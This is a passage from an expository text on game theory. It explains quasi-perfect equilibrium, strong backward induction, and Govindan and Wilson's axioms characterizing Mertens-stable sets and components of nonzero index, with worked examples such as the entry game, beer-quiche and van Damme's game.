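The 2006 paper replaces sequential equilibrium with van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium. A behaviour strategy profile is quasi-perfect if some sequence of completely mixed profiles converges to it and, at each information set, players use only actions that belong to an optimal continuation against the others' strategies in every profile of the sequence.

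For example, suppose that player 1 can do a job or hand it over to player 2. Both players get 1 if whoever does the job does it right, and 0 otherwise. Handing it over is part of a sequential equilibrium, because player 1 expects player 2 to do the job right. It is not part of a quasi-perfect equilibrium, because there player 1 allows for player 2's mistakes but not for their own. Handing the job over is also weakly dominated, and quasi-perfection rules out such choices at every information set, including those that equilibrium play never reaches.

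*Strong* backward induction requires more than a single quasi-perfect equilibrium in the solution. It considers every game tree and every choice of small lower bounds on the probability of each action and small upper bounds on the probability of suboptimal ones, where the bounds may differ between information sets. As the bounds shrink to zero, some equilibrium in the solution must be a limit of quasi-perfect play that respects them. In the game with the dummy player, bounds that make player 2's mistakes much more likely than player 1's force the solution to contain R, and the opposite bounds force it to contain L.

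*Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* proves, as its main theorem, that every solution that has this property and is invariant is also stable in the 1986 sense, except that it need not be minimal. Mertens-stable sets satisfy both assumptions, so such solutions exist in every game.

The proof turns any small strategy perturbation into mistakes in a game tree. To make the players' mistakes follow a completely mixed profile τ, we add each τᵢ as a duplicate strategy. Player i first decides whether to use τᵢ and, if not, chooses an ordinary pure strategy. We require τᵢ to have probability at least δ and suboptimal pure strategies to have probability at most δ². As δ goes to 0, almost all of player i's mistakes follow τᵢ, so the solution must contain an equilibrium that survives these mistakes.

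With three or more players, a set can survive every fixed mixture of mistakes and still fail when the mixture changes as the mistakes shrink. In the three-player game of Hillas, Vermeulen and Jansen, the two isolated points are needed only for changing mixtures. Govindan and Wilson write a changing mixture as a combination of finitely many fixed ones, with weights that may shrink at different rates, and add each fixed mixture to the game as a duplicate strategy.

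For two players, the paper also gives an exact test that involves no vanishing probabilities. A closed set of equilibria survives all small strategy perturbations if and only if, for every completely mixed profile τ, there are

- an equilibrium σ in the set,
- a profile σ̃ and a number λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1,

such that every pure strategy used in σ, and every one used in σ̃ if λ < 1, is a best reply both to σ and to ρ = (1 − λ)σ̃ + λτ.

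Here ρ describes what a player should expect when the other departs from σ, and it combines mistakes with deliberate adjustments. If the condition holds, the players can play (1 − t)σ + tρ for any small t. Payoffs in a two-player game are linear in the opponent's strategy, so all the intended strategies are still best replies. This gives an equilibrium near σ with mistakes of total size tλ.

In the entry game, take a τ in which player 1 plays L more than three times as often as R. If σ is in the Out component, player 1's best replies can only be Out and L, so adjustments cannot add weight to R. L therefore remains more than three times as likely as R in ρ, and player 2's only best reply to ρ is ℓ. But every equilibrium in the Out component uses r, so the component fails the test.

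Govindan and Wilson show that if a component fails the test in a signalling game with generic payoffs, adding some single duplicate strategy gives an equivalent game that has no proper equilibrium with the same outcome. Adding the even mixture of Out and L had this effect in the entry game.

Strong backward induction arguably assumes much of what the theorem proves, because it requires robustness to every pattern of mistakes in a tree, and invariance extends that robustness to every strategy perturbation. The later papers require only that each solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

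### Two players with generic payoffs

Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, assume that solutions are closed and connected and that they satisfy three conditions:

- Every equilibrium in a solution uses only undominated strategies.
- Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- Solutions do not depend on how we present the game. If we embed it in a larger game with more strategies and players, without changing the original players' possible mixed strategies or expected payoffs, the larger game's solutions must give the original ones when we translate them back.

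For two-player games with generic payoffs, they prove that every solution is then a Mertens-stable set. More precisely, it is a whole component of the equilibria in undominated strategies and satisfies the topological condition in Mertens's definition.

One quasi-perfect equilibrium can be enough here because, in a two-player game, player 2 has to interpret only player 1's mistakes. Adding duplicates can change which of those mistakes reduces player 1's payoff least, and therefore which one player 2 should expect. In the game with the dummy player, we would have to compare the mistakes of two different players.

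### Any number of players

For the general case, the 2025 paper by Govindan and Wilson drops the requirement of undominated strategies and extends the idea that irrelevant additions should not matter. Its axioms are:

- **Backward induction (Axiom B).** Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium of any tree with the given normal form.
- **Irrelevance of added strategies (Axiom D\*).** Solutions stay the same when we add weakly dominated strategies that create no new equilibria and do not change what players can believe about one another.
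- **Irrelevance of added players (Axiom I\*).** Solutions stay the same when we add outsiders whose presence does not affect the original players' choices or what they can believe.

The condition about beliefs in Axiom D\* requires that, whenever the players use the new strategies with small probability, some way of playing the original game would lead every player to rank their original strategies in the same order. A duplicate always meets this condition, but so does a duplicate that gives the player who uses it a slightly lower payoff. The new strategy may even represent a change in someone else's behaviour.

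This last possibility resolves the example with the dummy player. Suppose player 1 has a new strategy Z that pays 1/2, and player 3's payoffs after Z are the same as if only player 2 had slipped. Stay strictly dominates Z, so there are no new equilibria. In the translation, Z stands for a slip by player 2, which makes no difference to player 1. In a tree where player 1 first decides whether to stay and, if not, chooses between Slip and Z, player 1 almost always chooses Z after failing to stay, because Z pays more than Slip. Player 3 must therefore choose R. A similar new strategy for player 2 forces L. Since the additions may not change the solutions, every solution of the original game contains both equilibria and, being connected, the whole segment between them.

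Govindan and Wilson use the same method on the beer-quiche game, treating the weak and strong types as separate players. They give the weak type an added strategy that pays slightly less than mixing evenly between the two breakfasts. When the weak type uses it, player 2 sees what he would see if both types had mixed evenly. Under the quiche outcome, the weak type prefers the added strategy to beer, so when player 2 unexpectedly sees beer, the strong type is at least nine times as likely as the weak type to have chosen beer. Player 2 then does not fight, and the quiche outcome fails.

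A new strategy for one player can stand for another player's mistake only if that mistake does not matter to the first player. In most trees it does matter, so the proof also needs outsiders. Take two outsiders who play this game, with outsider 1 choosing the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Outsider 1 always chooses Top in equilibrium. If outsider 1 first decides whether to choose Top, the only consistent belief after any other move is that Middle has probability 2/3 and Bottom 1/3. Suppose Middle makes the strong type drink beer and Bottom makes the weak type drink beer, whatever that type intended. The outsiders' game then fixes how often these two accidents happen relative to each other.

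The weak type could still choose beer directly by mistake. Govindan and Wilson therefore add a dominated strategy that the weak type prefers to beer. This strategy replaces outsider 1's choice with Bottom. Outsider 2 must still believe that Middle is twice as likely as Bottom, so the weak type's mistakes count towards Bottom's one third. Player 2 again concludes that an unexpected beer probably came from the strong type.

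The general proof uses outsiders to turn an unsolvable fixed-point problem into a game. Suppose a solution of a generic game contains no Mertens-stable set. Then there is a continuous rule that takes each nearby pair of mistake probabilities and an equilibrium, and assigns mistake probabilities different from those in the pair. One outsider follows this rule. Another tries to match the first outsider's choice, and in doing so determines the insiders' mistakes. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium from this solution, the two outsiders' choices would have to match, which the rule makes impossible. The solution therefore violates Axiom B. If payoffs are not generic, such a rule may not exist even when the solution contains no stable set.

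The resulting theorem is that Mertens-stability satisfies all three axioms and that, in game trees with generic payoffs, every solution selected by a concept that satisfies them *contains* a Mertens-stable set. Every selected outcome is therefore the outcome of a stable set.

All three axioms are necessary. Perfect equilibrium satisfies D\* and I\* but not B. Without I\*, a solution concept could select Out in the entry game when player 1 chooses among Out, L and R in a single step, but exclude it when player 1 chooses in two steps.

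The axioms do not imply that every solution is a stable set, because components of nonzero index also satisfy them and are often larger. In two-player games, also requiring undominated strategies makes the solutions stable sets, because in these games an equilibrium is perfect exactly when it is admissible, and the stable sets are connected components of the perfect equilibria. With more players, adding admissibility does not strengthen the theorem. Requiring solutions to be as small as possible would make each one a stable set, but Govindan and Wilson reject this requirement because minimality has no justification in terms of rational decisions.

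### Stronger axioms for components of nonzero index

To characterize components of nonzero index, Govindan and Wilson drop the conditions about beliefs off the equilibrium path. Axiom D requires solutions to stay the same whenever we add weakly dominated strategies that create no new equilibria, whatever those strategies would pay the other players. Axiom I makes a similar change for added outsiders. Components of nonzero index, which Govindan and Wilson had identified in 2005 as the connected uniformly hyperstable sets, satisfy B, D and I. In the reduced normal form of any generic tree, every solution selected by a concept that satisfies these axioms is such a component. (The 2025 paper calls these components "essential".)

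Axiom D conflicts with admissibility, as Kohlberg and Mertens's game with rows T, M and B shows. With row T alone, player 2 is indifferent between L and R. Adding the strictly dominated row M makes L the only admissible choice, and adding B instead makes R the only one. The solutions therefore cannot be both the same in all these games and admissible in each. Axiom D\* avoids the conflict by allowing only the addition of rows against which player 2 is still indifferent.

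The two sets of axioms can also select different outcomes. Take van Damme's game, in which the Out component has index 0 but contains two Mertens-stable sets, and add a row W:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **W** | 1.9, 3 | 1.9, 0 | 1.9, 3 |

Out strictly dominates W, so the equilibria do not change. But suppose player 1 first decides whether to take Out and, if not, chooses among U, D and W. Player 2 will use C only after concluding that player 1 may have chosen either U or D. Once player 1 has declined Out, U and D can both be optimal only if C has probability 1/2. Player 1 then gets 1.5 from each, less than the 1.9 from W. So player 2 does not use C, and player 1 declines Out because U gives a payoff of 3.

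No sequential equilibrium of this tree has outcome Out, so Axioms B and D together exclude Out from the original game. Axiom D\* does not apply to W. For player 2, C is at least as good as either L or R against any mixture of Out, U and D, but worse than both against W.

W changes nothing on the equilibrium path, since player 1 takes Out and player 2 expects this. Off the path, W gives player 2 a new reason to avoid C. This change to the game is relevant under Axiom D\* but not under Axiom D, because no player would use W in equilibrium.

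### Choosing between the two concepts

Govindan and Wilson prefer stability. They consider admissibility fundamental, and they see it as a weakness that Axiom D does not link beliefs in the two games. Predictions in applied models often depend on what players would believe after an unexpected move, so an axiom that does not account for a change in those beliefs may treat different situations as the same.

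In trees with generic payoffs, the objection about admissibility mainly concerns what players plan to do off the equilibrium path. Suppose a firm would lose money by entering a market, whether the incumbent shared the market or started a price war, and a price war would also hurt the incumbent. The firm stays out in every equilibrium, so there is only one component, with index +1. It includes equilibria in which the incumbent plans a price war, which is a weakly dominated strategy. In the only stable set, the incumbent plans to share, but the firm stays out under both concepts.

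The disagreement about van Damme's game matters more, because only stability allows Out. There is a case for Axiom D here, because modellers routinely leave out options that nobody would choose, and may not know what payoffs those options would give the other players. If Out is a good prediction only when W is absent, the modeller has to be sure that nothing like W exists. The case is weaker if the rules of the game fix all the available moves, as in an auction or a vote. Player 2 then has no reason to consider W, and using W to reject Out would rule out an equilibrium that survives every mistake the players can make.

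Components of nonzero index are also much easier to find than stable sets, and Govindan and Wilson concede that stability is hard to check. In van Damme's game, we could work out the Out component's index from one strict equilibrium, but to show that Out is stable we had to track its equilibria for every possible ratio of mistakes.

Stability can remain the standard despite this difficulty, because every component of nonzero index contains a Mertens-stable set. An outcome whose component has nonzero index is therefore acceptable under both concepts. Only the stronger axioms reject a component for having index 0, and such a component may or may not contain a stable set.

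Neither set of axioms determines a unique solution concept, since a concept can satisfy the axioms and still be more selective. Klaus Ritzberger and coauthors, for example, accept the outcomes of a component of nonzero index only if it lies in a suitable block. A block restricts each player to some of their pure strategies so that every component lies entirely inside or entirely outside it, and the indices of the components inside add up to +1. According to a preliminary analysis by Govindan and Wilson, this concept also satisfies Axioms B, D and I.
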